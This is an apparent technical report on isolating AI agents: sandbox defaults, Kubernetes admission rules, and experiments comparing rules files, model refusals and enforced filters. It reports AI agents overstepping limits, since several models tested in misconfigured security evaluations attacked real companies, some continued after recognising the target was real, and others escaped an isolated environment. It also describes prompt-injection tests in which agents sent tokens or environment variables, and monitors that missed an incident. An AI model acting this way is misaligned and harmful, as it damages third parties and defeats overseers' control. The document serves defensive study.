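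An example in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* specifies read-only access for an agent to GitHub and to npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The GitHub entry includes `enforcement: enforce`, but the npm entry omits it. Under the default that NVIDIA documents, OpenShell would therefore log an attempt to publish a package to npm and then allow it.

The Landlock default resembles Claude Code's default of running commands unsandboxed when a package is missing. OpenShell reports a serious finding when it starts without file limits, but this helps only if someone reads it. Operators who use a microVM or gVisor should also check that the file limits are active, because Landlock then depends on the sandbox's kernel, not the host's.

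OpenShell is stricter and rejects any policy that runs the agent as root or makes the whole file system writable. If a policy loaded from disk fails these checks, OpenShell uses a restrictive default instead.

On Kubernetes, OpenShell's standard installation sets the AppArmor profile for the agent's container to `unconfined`, which turns it off, because the profile could stop the supervisor from setting up its network isolation. OpenClaw rejects the same setting as dangerous. This tradeoff may be reasonable, because the supervisor adds its own restrictions before the agent starts, but the container has one fewer layer of protection than its operator might assume. NVIDIA lets operators instead supply a profile that permits the setup.

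### NVIDIA's test and hardware monitor

When the agent tries to connect to a host outside its policy, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the request to the operator. If the operator approves it, the host stays in that sandbox's policy until the operator recreates the sandbox.

NVIDIA tested the use of an AI model to review such requests. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, agents tried to get write access to a protected GitHub repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. The reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and none of the agents changed the repository.

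The result supports running a fixed check after an AI reviewer, since one mistake in 416 could be enough to lose a repository. But the evidence is weak. NVIDIA tested its own product for nine hours in total, and because the one proposal that got past the reviewer was malformed, the test doesn't show whether OpenShell would have stopped a well-formed policy with the same permission. OpenShell has a tool that uses formal logic to check what a policy permits, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, but someone still has to specify what to forbid.

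In September 2026, NVIDIA made OpenShell part of a larger platform that includes a monitor called Sentry. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), Sentry runs on a network processor between the agent and its model, and can isolate an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. Because Sentry runs on a separate processor, it would still constrain an agent that had taken over the host's kernel. However, it requires NVIDIA hardware, and HotHardware found few details of how it contains an agent. Few operators of a weekly reporting agent would have a use for it.

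With either product, each organisation has to write its own rules for what an agent should be allowed to do, as Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out.

### Kubernetes admission rules

Some agents, unlike the reporting agent, manage other programs. Suppose an operations agent looks after an online shop running on Kubernetes and is allowed to restart a service when it fails. If the agent deleted the checkout service or reduced it to zero running copies, customers couldn't pay.

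Every change to the cluster goes through a central program, the API server. It first checks the role of the account that sent the request, which determines what kinds of action the account may take and in which namespaces. These are named sections of the cluster, unrelated to the Linux namespaces that isolate containers. The server then applies admission rules, which check the content of the request. For example, a role can only permit or forbid scaling as a whole, so an admission rule is needed to allow scaling to three copies but not to zero.

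Podala Narasimha gives an example policy for accounts that belong to agents.

| Agent's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Change a service in Kubernetes' own namespaces or in the one that contains the agents | Refused |
| Delete a service | Refused, with advice to propose the change for human review |
| Reduce a service to zero copies | Refused |
| Restart a service or change it to three copies | Passes these rules, but the account's role must also permit it |

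These rules still hold if the agent's own tool policy is wrong. For example, an operator might forget to restrict the scaling tool, or the agent might bypass the tool and contact the API server with a stolen token. The API server rejects the request either way, because it checks only the account and the requested change, not the agent's prompt, settings or container.

The sample tool policy in the same paper is stricter than intended. A table in the paper allows agents to make changes automatically in the development environment, but the policy denies by default and has no rule permitting restarts or scaling there, so it blocks them. This omission only prevents useful work, but a rule that allowed too much could leave the admission rules as the only protection.

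Podala Narasimha tested none of this on a running cluster, and the example would need some care in practice.

The rules in the paper's printed example apply only to accounts in the `agents` namespace. In the full design, the agent can't contact the API server, and a separate tool server in another namespace sends the request on its behalf. Elsewhere in the paper, Podala Narasimha calls for rules that also match the tools' accounts, but an operator who copied only the printed example would leave the normal route unprotected. The same problem arises if the tool server acts as the person who made the request, because the API server then applies the rules to that person's account.

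The example also covers only deployments and stateful sets. Its rules don't check requests to delete an entire namespace, which would also remove the services in it. The agent's role has to exclude permission to delete namespaces or edit the admission rules.

A Kubernetes admission policy has no effect until a second object, the binding, activates it. The binding in the example both denies and records forbidden requests. If an operator sets it only to record them, the agent can still delete the service and the deletion is only logged, much as in OpenShell's audit mode. To test the rules, an operator can create a harmless service, then try to delete it and scale it to zero from the account that will send the agent's requests.

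### Permitted domains, folders and credentials

A default-deny network is only as strict as its exceptions. Podala Narasimha's sample network policy lets an agent contact one external host, the model provider's, as well as the tool gateway and the cluster's name server. Even this leaves two ways for data to leave:

- The agent can look up any host name, and a lookup can carry a small amount of data to whoever runs that domain. Limiting lookups to the names that the agent needs would close most of this gap.
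- The agent has to send text to its model, so the provider receives any secret that the agent reads. Only keeping the secret away from the agent prevents that.

Domain-name rules also have drawbacks. Ordinary Kubernetes network rules use IP addresses, but most outside services change theirs too often for this to be practical. Microsoft charges extra for domain-name rules and warns that they may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests a second. Amazon's built-in network rules don't support domain names, so customers have to install other software.

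Shared folders can undo much of the isolation in all these systems. A Docker Sandbox can access only the project folder unless the engineer adds others. An added folder is writable unless the engineer puts `:ro` after its path, as with OpenClaw's bind mounts. OpenShell has safer defaults. It blocks host folders until an administrator enables them, and then mounts them read-only by default. NVIDIA still warns that such mounts can negate OpenShell's file policy.

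Sharing only the project folder with a Docker Sandbox still carries a risk, because the agent can edit the project's build script. If a developer then builds the project on the host, the script runs outside the microVM with the developer's rights. Cambridge tells its engineers to keep reviewing the agent's changes before merging them, and it would be wise to review changes to build scripts before running them.

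Some harmful actions don't break any rule. The operations agent is allowed to restart services, so it could keep restarting the checkout service when the real fault is in a database. Podala Narasimha considers such runaway actions the most likely harm in practice, because they need no attacker, and recommends a limit on repeated changes to the same service. After a few failed attempts, the agent has to hand the problem to a person.

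Credentials raise a similar problem. Keeping a key outside the sandbox stops the agent from copying it, but the agent can still use it. Suppose OpenShell adds a write-access GitHub token to the agent's requests, and the policy permits those requests. An injected instruction could then make the agent approve its own changes or remove a branch's protection, even if the file limits, the proxy and a separate kernel were all working as configured.

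OpenShell can narrow this access by the type of request. Its `read-write` setting excludes DELETE but permits POST, PUT and PATCH, which can do as much damage on many services. NVIDIA's example adds deny rules against reviewing pull requests and changing branch protection. The operator has to think of every other harmful request, and the rules work only if the proxy can interpret the service's format. In GraphQL, for instance, reads and deletions can both arrive as POST requests, so the operator has to set `protocol` to `graphql` for OpenShell to tell them apart.

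Giving the agent a read-only GitHub token is simpler. GitHub then rejects any change, even if OpenShell is in audit mode or the operator has forgotten a deny rule.

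## Experiments comparing enforced blocks with written rules and model refusals

A read-only GitHub token stops the reporting agent from changing a repository even if the agent ignores its instructions. Many operators rely on weaker measures, either writing limits in a rules file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent reads as ordinary text, or trusting the model to refuse harmful requests. Several 2026 experiments give some idea of how well these measures work, but none directly compares a rules file, a refusal and an enforced block under the same conditions.

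### A rules file and a filter

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026) reports a test of whether a rules file keeps coding agents from crossing security boundaries. Dhuri, an independent researcher, preregistered the study by depositing the hypotheses, scoring rules and analysis code before the first run that counted, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

The study used Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Each agent ran as an ordinary user in a container that could reach only the model vendor's service and a mock service, a local program that stood in for a real service. Dhuri turned off all permission prompts and Codex CLI's own sandbox to measure the file's effect separately, so the results don't show how well Claude Code's permission system would have worked.

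The agents worked on small repositories with no rules file, with a rules file, or with a neutral file of similar length that contained no checkable rules. Some of the repositories tempted the agent to cross one of four boundaries:

- **Refused address.** The approved web address rejects the agent's request. The documentation describes an older one, marked "do not use", that would complete the job.
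- **Destructive shortcut.** The agent's access token doesn't work. A more powerful token is in a file the task doesn't need, and the documentation describes an administrator's command that destroys data.
- **Planted instruction.** Text that the agent reads during the task, such as a README file, tells it to send its token to another address on the service.
- **Planted package.** A file recommends an invented software package for a job that Python's standard library can do.

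For these tests, the rules file had an extra rule about the boundary being tested. Three agents each worked on five repositories for each boundary, which gave 15 runs with each type of file. The tests left out Gemini CLI because its prepaid credit had run out.

For the first three boundaries, Dhuri placed a filter between the agent and the mock service. The filter compared each request with a fixed deny list, blocked any match and logged it. No model was involved in the decision, and the agent couldn't change the log.

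### Attempts to cross the boundaries

With the filter on, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs. They sent 11 forbidden requests, and the filter blocked every one. With the neutral file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

| Boundary | No file, filter on | Rules file, filter on | Neutral file, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused address | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
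| Destructive shortcut | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

The mock service itself rejected the requests in the three destructive runs because the agent had used the wrong token or request type. It accepted the request in each of the other four runs, and two of those requests contained the agent's token. The package test had no filter, and in one of its 45 runs Codex CLI added the invented package under the neutral file.

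OpenCode made all five blocked attempts and accounted for six of the seven runs in which a request got through. The study can't separate the effect of the OpenCode program from that of the DeepSeek model. Claude Code never sent a forbidden request, but it had only 15 chances at each of these boundaries.

In one run with the rules file, OpenCode sent seven requests to the destructive address, using several request types and two different tokens. The filter rejected them all. OpenCode's final message then pointed out that the rules file required a second person's confirmation, which OpenCode didn't have.

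In another run, with no filter, OpenCode followed a planted instruction to send its token to an extra address. It then warned the user about the instruction and explained that it had complied because the address belonged to a service on the same machine. A warning like this helps an operator investigate, but it comes after the agent has sent the token.

### What the script error prevented

Dhuri had planned to test the repositories with no file and those with the rules file twice each, once with the filter on and once with it off. But the run script always turned the filter on, and Dhuri noticed only on 12 November, more than two weeks after the runs. So the study can't show how often agents would have crossed these boundaries if a rules file had been the only protection.

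The attempt rate was about 6% with the filter and 16% without it, but this doesn't show that the filter discouraged attempts, because the runs without it used a different file and took place later. Agents also learned from the error message that a filter had blocked them, which could have made them stop or try another way. For one repository, the filter removed the planted instruction from the service's reply, so agents in six of the 90 runs never saw it.

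The sample is also small. Each agent worked on each repository only once with each type of file, so the results don't show how much outcomes vary by chance. The preregistered plan required at least 20 runs per group for a verdict. The study had 15, so it reached no verdict on any of the four boundaries. Even zero crossings in 15 runs would be compatible with a true rate of around 20%. The difference between three attempts without the rules file and two with it is very weak evidence that the file had an effect.

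The filter blocked every request, which isn't surprising because Dhuri built the boundaries and could list each forbidden address in advance. Operators of real systems may not know every route to a harmful action, as the repeated fixes to OpenClaw's file limits showed. Still, the result shows that the filter's decisions didn't depend on how the agent interpreted its instructions.

### Effects of written rules

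The rules file seems to have changed one behaviour. In the destructive test, OpenCode found the powerful token and used it in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, which prohibited using any credential it hadn't received for the task, it tried to use the token in only one run, and the filter blocked the request. Five runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the change is large enough to suggest that such a rule is worth writing.

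Other research suggests that written rules can have strong effects. Dhuri cites a study by Xu and Wu on agents whose instruction files were out of date. Adding one sentence to those files raised the share of choices that followed the actual code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Dhuri also cites ContextCov, a system that turns written rules into checks outside the model. Agents complied 88.3% of the time with the checks and 67.0% of the time when the same rules were only in the prompt. Rules in the prompt alone therefore failed about a third of the time, which makes them a poor way to protect a password.

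Rules files can also cause mistakes. Dhuri's file required a special key on any request that a program might repeat, such as a payment, and the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex CLI added the key to parts of the program where the task didn't require it. Its average score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

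In 11 of 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete even though the program failed more than half of the hidden tests. These reports may have been honest, because the program passed the tests that the agent had written. The agent's reading of the rule was also defensible, but Dhuri had written the hidden tests to fit a looser reading.

Switching to another model may therefore change the effect of a rules file without any edit to the file, while a read-only mount has the same effect with every model. Using both makes sense for the reporting agent. An instruction in `AGENTS.md` not to edit the source code should reduce pointless attempts, and the mount blocks any that still occur.

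### API keys in the agents' environment

Dhuri's test program also left a security hole that wasn't part of the experiment. It put API keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek in every agent's environment variables. Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode each needed one of these keys, but no agent needed all four.

In one run, OpenCode listed its environment and printed all four keys, so they also went to the company that ran its model. Dhuri found no run in which an agent used another vendor's key, and no request to the mock service that contained a key. Dhuri later revoked the keys and removed them from the published data.

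The container and the filter couldn't have prevented this, because reading an environment variable requires no forbidden request and the agent's network had to allow the connection to its model. Giving each agent only its own key would fix the problem, but keeping the key in a proxy outside the container is better. Listing the environment variables in a test container before the first run would have revealed the mistake.

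### Model refusals in OpenClaw

The Dhuri study measured what agents did when a task encouraged them to cross a boundary. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (March 2026), Shan, Xin and colleagues instead gave OpenClaw 47 harmful or suspicious requests and counted how many the system stopped. The requests included reading password files, scheduling jobs, deleting project files and running encoded commands. They repeated the test with six models.

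The study's best-known result is probably its average defence rate of 17% for sandbox escapes, which mainly measures how often the models refused. The "sandbox" was just a workspace folder on a Mac, and the test program logged attempts to open files outside it but didn't block them. The result therefore provides little information about OpenClaw's container.

The requests also made refusal less likely. The three the paper discusses all asked the agent to read a system file outside the workspace, one by a relative path, one by its full path and one through a symbolic link. Reading a system file is often legitimate, and the user asked for it directly. A model can't be expected to enforce a folder boundary when it has no clear reason to think the request is wrong.

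In OpenClaw's default container, which has no network and a read-only root, the same commands would have searched the container's own file system. The request for the system's list of host names would have succeeded, but it would have returned the container's list and revealed nothing about the Mac, so a count of refusals would not reflect this protection.

The 17% also rests on very few tests. It matches three successes in 18 attempts, assuming that each of the six models received the three requests once. The paper elsewhere lists seven requests in this category, including network scans and file transfers, so it isn't clear which ones the average covers. It also isn't clear whether the average includes an approval system that Shan and colleagues added in the second part of the study.

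The differences between models are more informative, because only the model changed. Without the approval system, OpenClaw stopped 83.0% of the requests with Claude Opus 4.6 but only 17.0% with DeepSeek V3.2. An operator who relied on refusals could lose most of the protection by switching to a cheaper model. These are early-2026 models, so the ranking may no longer hold.

In one request, which resembled the threat to the reporting agent, the user asked for a summary of a file that contained an instruction to send out environment variables. Claude and Qwen refused the instruction with and without the approval system, while Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed it both times. GPT's behaviour varied. One file isn't enough to give a reliable rate for any model, but the test shows that some models would still follow a fairly obvious injected instruction.

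### Adding human approval

The approval system checked each tool call before running it. It let known safe commands through, looked for signs of harmful intent and compared the call with 35 patterns associated with attacks. It denied the most dangerous calls and held other risky ones for human approval. If nobody answered in time, it denied the call.

| Model | Stopped without approval system | Stopped with it | Additional requests stopped |
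|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 |

The approval system helped every model, but the two with the greatest need for it benefited least. With DeepSeek, 38 of the 47 requests still got through. Shan and colleagues explain that fixed patterns miss new forms of an attack, and that the system checks each call separately. It can therefore miss a harmful action that an agent splits into harmless-looking steps. OpenClaw's own command policy and Claude Code's command rules have a similar weakness.

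The table doesn't show how well people make these decisions, and Shan and colleagues leave tests with real operators to future work. A person might catch a request that the patterns misclassify, but might also approve a dangerous one after seeing dozens of harmless prompts.

Shan and colleagues recommend running agents in containers or virtual machines, with file limits enforced by the operating system. Their study supports this advice only indirectly, since it shows that refusals and pattern checks leave large gaps but doesn't test whether a container would close them.

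### Permissions declared in public repositories

Written rules and refusals may be unreliable, but few configuration files for AI agents appear to declare explicit permissions as well. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, June 2026) reports a study of 10,008 public GitHub repositories, of which only 846 contained such files. A search program found explicit permissions in 31 of the 6,145 files, or 0.5%.

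| Type of file | Files | Files with explicit permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude configuration | 5,441 | 28 |
| Cursor rules | 443 | 2 |
| Copilot instructions | 261 | 1 |
| GitHub Actions workflows, for comparison | 24,436 | 8,158 |

GitHub Actions workflows are files that tell GitHub how to build and test a project automatically. A third of them declared permissions. The figure for agents is less alarming than this comparison suggests, because workflows have a standard place for permissions, while most of the agent files were probably prose. Madatha describes files such as `CLAUDE.md` as natural-language instructions, but doesn't count how many of the 6,145 files contained only text. The study also included everything in the `.claude` folder, which can hold Claude Code's permission settings as well as many files that would never contain permissions.

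A project with one settings file and twenty instruction files would have a rate below 5% even if its permissions were perfect. The share of repositories with at least one permission declaration would be a better measure, but the study doesn't report it. Permissions can also be in a user's personal settings, a company's managed settings or the start command of a container, none of which the study could include.

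Madatha calls the finding "indicative" because agent files have no common format for permissions and the search program was fragile. Six of the program's initial 37 matches were wrong, and the total is small enough that a few missed declarations would noticeably change the result. Madatha also developed a product, Rel(AI)Build, to fill the gap that the study describes. The figure is therefore weak evidence that most agents run without limits, but it suggests that people who share agent configurations mostly share instructions.

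The same declared permissions can be enforced in one coding tool and be little more than a written request in another. Rel(AI)Build can translate one set of permissions into the formats of seven coding tools. Madatha notes that Claude Code checks an agent's list of allowed tools, while Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do little or nothing to enforce a list set in an individual agent's definition.

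People also copy these files between projects. About 10% of the configuration files in the study, including workflows, were exact duplicates of files in unrelated repositories. An operator who copies a rules file may get instructions meant for another project or added by an attacker.

### Finding unnecessary permissions

A malicious rules file might tell an agent to upload project files before it finishes a task. The agent could do both, and its finished code would look normal. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect such a request by checking whether the agent can do its work without the permissions the request requires.

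Their example is a rules file that tells the agent to upload an archive while it renames a function. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to another machine. Aletheia tests these permissions as follows:

1. A language model translates the rules file into a list of separate permissions.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox that grants all of them, along with the basic permissions for the task.
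3. Aletheia restores the project, removes one permission from the sandbox and runs the agent again with the same rules file and task.
4. It tests the finished code from both runs. If both versions pass, the task didn't need the missing permission, and Aletheia flags the rules file as suspicious.
5. It puts the permission back and repeats the test for each of the others.

Testing three permissions takes four runs, one with everything allowed and three that each remove one permission. Every run includes the instruction to upload the archive, so the only planned difference is what the sandbox permits.

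Removing an entry from the list doesn't always remove access. If the agent may read a whole folder, for example, deleting its permission to read one file in that folder changes nothing. Aletheia therefore also checks that the second sandbox is stricter than the first. Let *C* be the full set of permissions and *C*₋ₚ the set without permission *p*. Let *A* be the operations that a set allows, and let *Y* and *Y*₋ₚ be the code that the agent produces with each set. Permission *p* is unnecessary for the task if:

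Pass(*Y*) and Pass(*Y*₋ₚ) and *A*(*C*₋ₚ) ⊊ *A*(*C*)

The last part means that *C*₋ₚ allows only some of the operations that *C* allows.

Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 rules files containing attacks and 85 harmless ones. It flagged all the attacks and three of the harmless files, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. Checking a harmless file took an average of 44 seconds and cost about 22 US cents, which is fast and cheap enough for a company to check every new rules file before using it.

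The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well Aletheia would work elsewhere. Shi and colleagues tested all 399 files with a single model on the same small task, renaming a function. Most attacks need something that renaming a function doesn't, such as a network connection. An attack that needs only the task's own permissions, such as an instruction to insert a flaw into the source code, would leave Aletheia with nothing to remove. The experiment also didn't include attackers who knew about the method and tried to evade it.

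If one rules file in a thousand were malicious and Aletheia's false alarm rate stayed at 3.5%, it would flag about 35 harmless files for each real attack. A person therefore needs to review each flagged file. Shi and colleagues say that an unnecessary permission isn't proof of bad intent, because a harmless rule may support work that the test task didn't include.

The results also don't give an operator a complete minimum set of permissions. Suppose an agent has two editing tools and can do the job with either one. Aletheia would classify each as unnecessary, but removing both would stop the agent from doing the job. A failed run doesn't prove that a permission is necessary either, because the agent may have made a mistake.

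Operators can use the same approach by hand to tighten a sandbox. For the reporting agent, they could prepare a small repository where they know which files lack tests, then run the report with and without network access. If both reports are correct, the agent can probably do without the network. But the test repository has to cover everything the weekly job does. If the agent also checks GitHub for people who have promised to write missing tests, a trial run without any such promises would wrongly suggest that the agent doesn't need the network.

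## Misconfigured agent test environments in 2026

A trial without network access is informative only if the network is really off. In several security tests in 2026, the network was on although the AI companies whose agents were being tested believed it was off, and the agents got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the first three of these cases to become public. Meta confirmed another on 5 August, and Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had reached three companies in May.

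All these tests used environments run by Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that checks AI models for security risks before release. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular typically tells a model that it is in a safe environment and instructs it to carry out a cyberattack. The agents were therefore assigned to attack a target, which tests a network boundary far more than writing a weekly report on missing tests would. Anthropic's models also ran without the safeguards that normally block such attacks, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

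### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic intended the environments to be sealed off from the internet, and its prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines Claude used during the exercises were connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither Anthropic's July post nor Irregular's account identifies the incorrect setting, which could have been a container's network mode, a firewall rule or something else. Anthropic calls the environment in the Opus 4.7 incident a container but doesn't use the word for the others.

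The table includes a fourth incident, which Anthropic reported in September.

| Model | Runs | What it reached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 outside systems that ran software the model had published, and a security company's database | Decided it was still in a simulation and continued |
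| Internal research model | 1 | One company's online application | Eventually stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Third parties' systems | Not yet analysed in the same depth |

Anthropic did not notice the first three incidents when they happened. It found them in a search of its own records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and identified the three incidents on 24 July. The search covered 141,006 runs, and the earliest incident dated from April. Two of the three affected organisations had not detected anything, and Anthropic had not yet managed to contact the third.

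The search also missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and discovered that the Opus 4.6 incident had taken place in January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

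Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them with stricter rules for outside testers. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal test sandboxes to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person when it detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access.

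Anthropic had already started a company-wide security effort in April that included blocking all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, but the company overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other firms.

### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed much less. Reuters (2026) reports that an error by Irregular gave one of Meta's models unintended internet access, and that the model then hacked another company. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) calls Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Meta didn't name the company or disclose the incorrect setting. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reports that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the company's internal systems. These details come from unnamed sources, so they are less certain than the breach itself.

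Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that Gemini wasn't supposed to be able to get online in Google's test either, but again there are no public details of the setting. Gemini got into a service belonging to a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional one, and into protected systems at two other companies. Google said that in each case the model stopped once it identified the company as real.

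*Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of the breaches from Irregular at the end of July, not from its own monitoring. Google told the three companies but made no public announcement until the Journal reported the story, saying the model had done no damage. It also worked with Irregular on changes to Irregular's testing, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

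OpenAI's models had the same problem in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) describes an exercise in which a model got into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name.

### Irregular's explanation

Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular says the breaches at all four AI companies came from one issue. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains that its engineers invented a company name for an exercise and checked it against existing companies and websites, but missed a little-known domain. Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run, because somebody could register a matching domain after the first check.

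The name caused harm only because the environment was connected to the internet. On a sealed network, an agent that looked for the real company would have found nothing. A better name check also wouldn't have helped in the Mythos 5 and research-model incidents, where the affected companies were unrelated to the exercise.

The more basic error was that Irregular and its customers had different ideas about network access. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the evaluations typically had internet access and that the two sides hadn't fully agreed on how they should run. Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. An engineer at Irregular could therefore have thought a connected machine was normal, while Anthropic wrote a prompt for a disconnected one.

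Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. This difference may be partly because Irregular's post focuses on the exercise with the matching name.

After the incidents, Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and added safeguards. It also promised more manual review of what models do during tests and a clearer process for agreeing on each exercise's setup with customers.

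### Checking the network before a run

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, allow connections only to the model's API, keep the API keys outside the environment and verify the configuration before every evaluation.

The most direct way to verify that a test environment blocks outside connections is to try making one from inside it. Someone who only reads the settings can miss a rule applied elsewhere, or an OpenClaw container that still has its old network.

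An operator can run the following checks with harmless addresses.

| Attempt from inside | Expected result | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Load an outside web page by name | Fails | An open internet connection |
| Connect to an outside server by its IP address | Fails | A network that blocks name lookups but not connections |
| Look up an outside host name | Fails | A route for small amounts of data |
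| Connect to a permitted address, such as the model's API | Succeeds | A missing program or other fault that makes every attempt fail |
| Connect to the simulated target | Succeeds | A broken exercise |

Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every exercise is solvable before they start. This check matters because in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents, the agent turned to the internet after it had trouble reaching its simulated target.

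The fourth check guards against a false pass, such as when a connection fails only because a slim image lacks `curl`. The reporting agent's container has no permitted address, so its operator should instead confirm that the test program is installed and works on a connected machine.

The operator should repeat the tests from every machine the agent can control, because a test from the agent's own container would miss an open connection on a simulated target that the agent later takes over. Anthropic's description of the error concerns the machines Claude accessed during the exercise, which may have included more than the one where it started.

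The checks should run in the environment the agent will use, just before the agent starts, and the run should fail closed if any result is wrong. This would also catch harmless mistakes, such as the filter Dhuri's script left on.

A connection test can find an open path but not an unknown flaw. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, so the environment would probably have passed such a test. The Irish Times links Irregular to that breach, but OpenAI treats the breach as a separate incident, and EDRM (2026) says that Irregular wasn't involved. To look for such flaws, Anthropic wants testers to have the model itself try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

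### Why the prompt did not replace a network block

Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but didn't tell it to stay off the internet or which systems it was allowed to attack. Irregular says its instructions included the target's internal addresses. Even if they did, giving an agent the target's addresses doesn't forbid it from looking elsewhere.

The false statement may have made the outcome worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, when the description would be false and could mislead the model.

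Better wording would probably have helped with some models but not all. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. It revised this explanation in September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence:

- Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead with the attack significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.
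- Mythos 5 behaved much the same when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- The internal research model had stopped on its own in the actual incident, but it continued in most of the reruns.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems, but even a much lower rate would be too high for an evaluation that runs thousands of times.

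By comparison, the prompt in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute did set limits. According to OpenAI, it named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't. The institute had deliberately left the internet on so that the agents could download tools, but hadn't explained what else they could do with it. It identified 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

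Monitoring that depends on the model's account of events can fail for the same reason as a prompt. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A network block would have stopped the connection regardless of the model's reasoning. Anthropic thinks that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

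### How common such errors are

The incidents don't show how often environments were misconfigured. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular reports fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations. Both figures count only runs in which an agent did something harmful, so they leave out environments with an open connection that the agent never used, and there may have been many more of those.

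The number of AI companies involved doesn't show how common these misconfigurations are either. Four companies reported breaches, but they all used the same supplier and Irregular attributes the breaches to the same issue, so they aren't four independent errors. Other testing firms may be more careful, or they may not have looked for similar errors.

There is some evidence of mistakes beyond Irregular. When Anthropic reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes, it found "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of". None led to a breach of outside systems, and Anthropic didn't say how many there were or how many involved the network.

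The list of known cases is also incomplete, because it includes only those that someone looked for and chose to publish. In August, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other customers (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public six weeks later.

Network logs could provide better figures, since they might show which environments had contacted outside addresses even when no harm followed. In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone had collected such logs, who was responsible for reviewing them, and whether anyone had noticed unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July. He had asked about early warnings in August and said Anthropic's reply didn't address the question.

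METR's investigation may answer some of this, because Anthropic has agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and access to its employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers the use of AI in Anthropic's research and is separate from the investigation.
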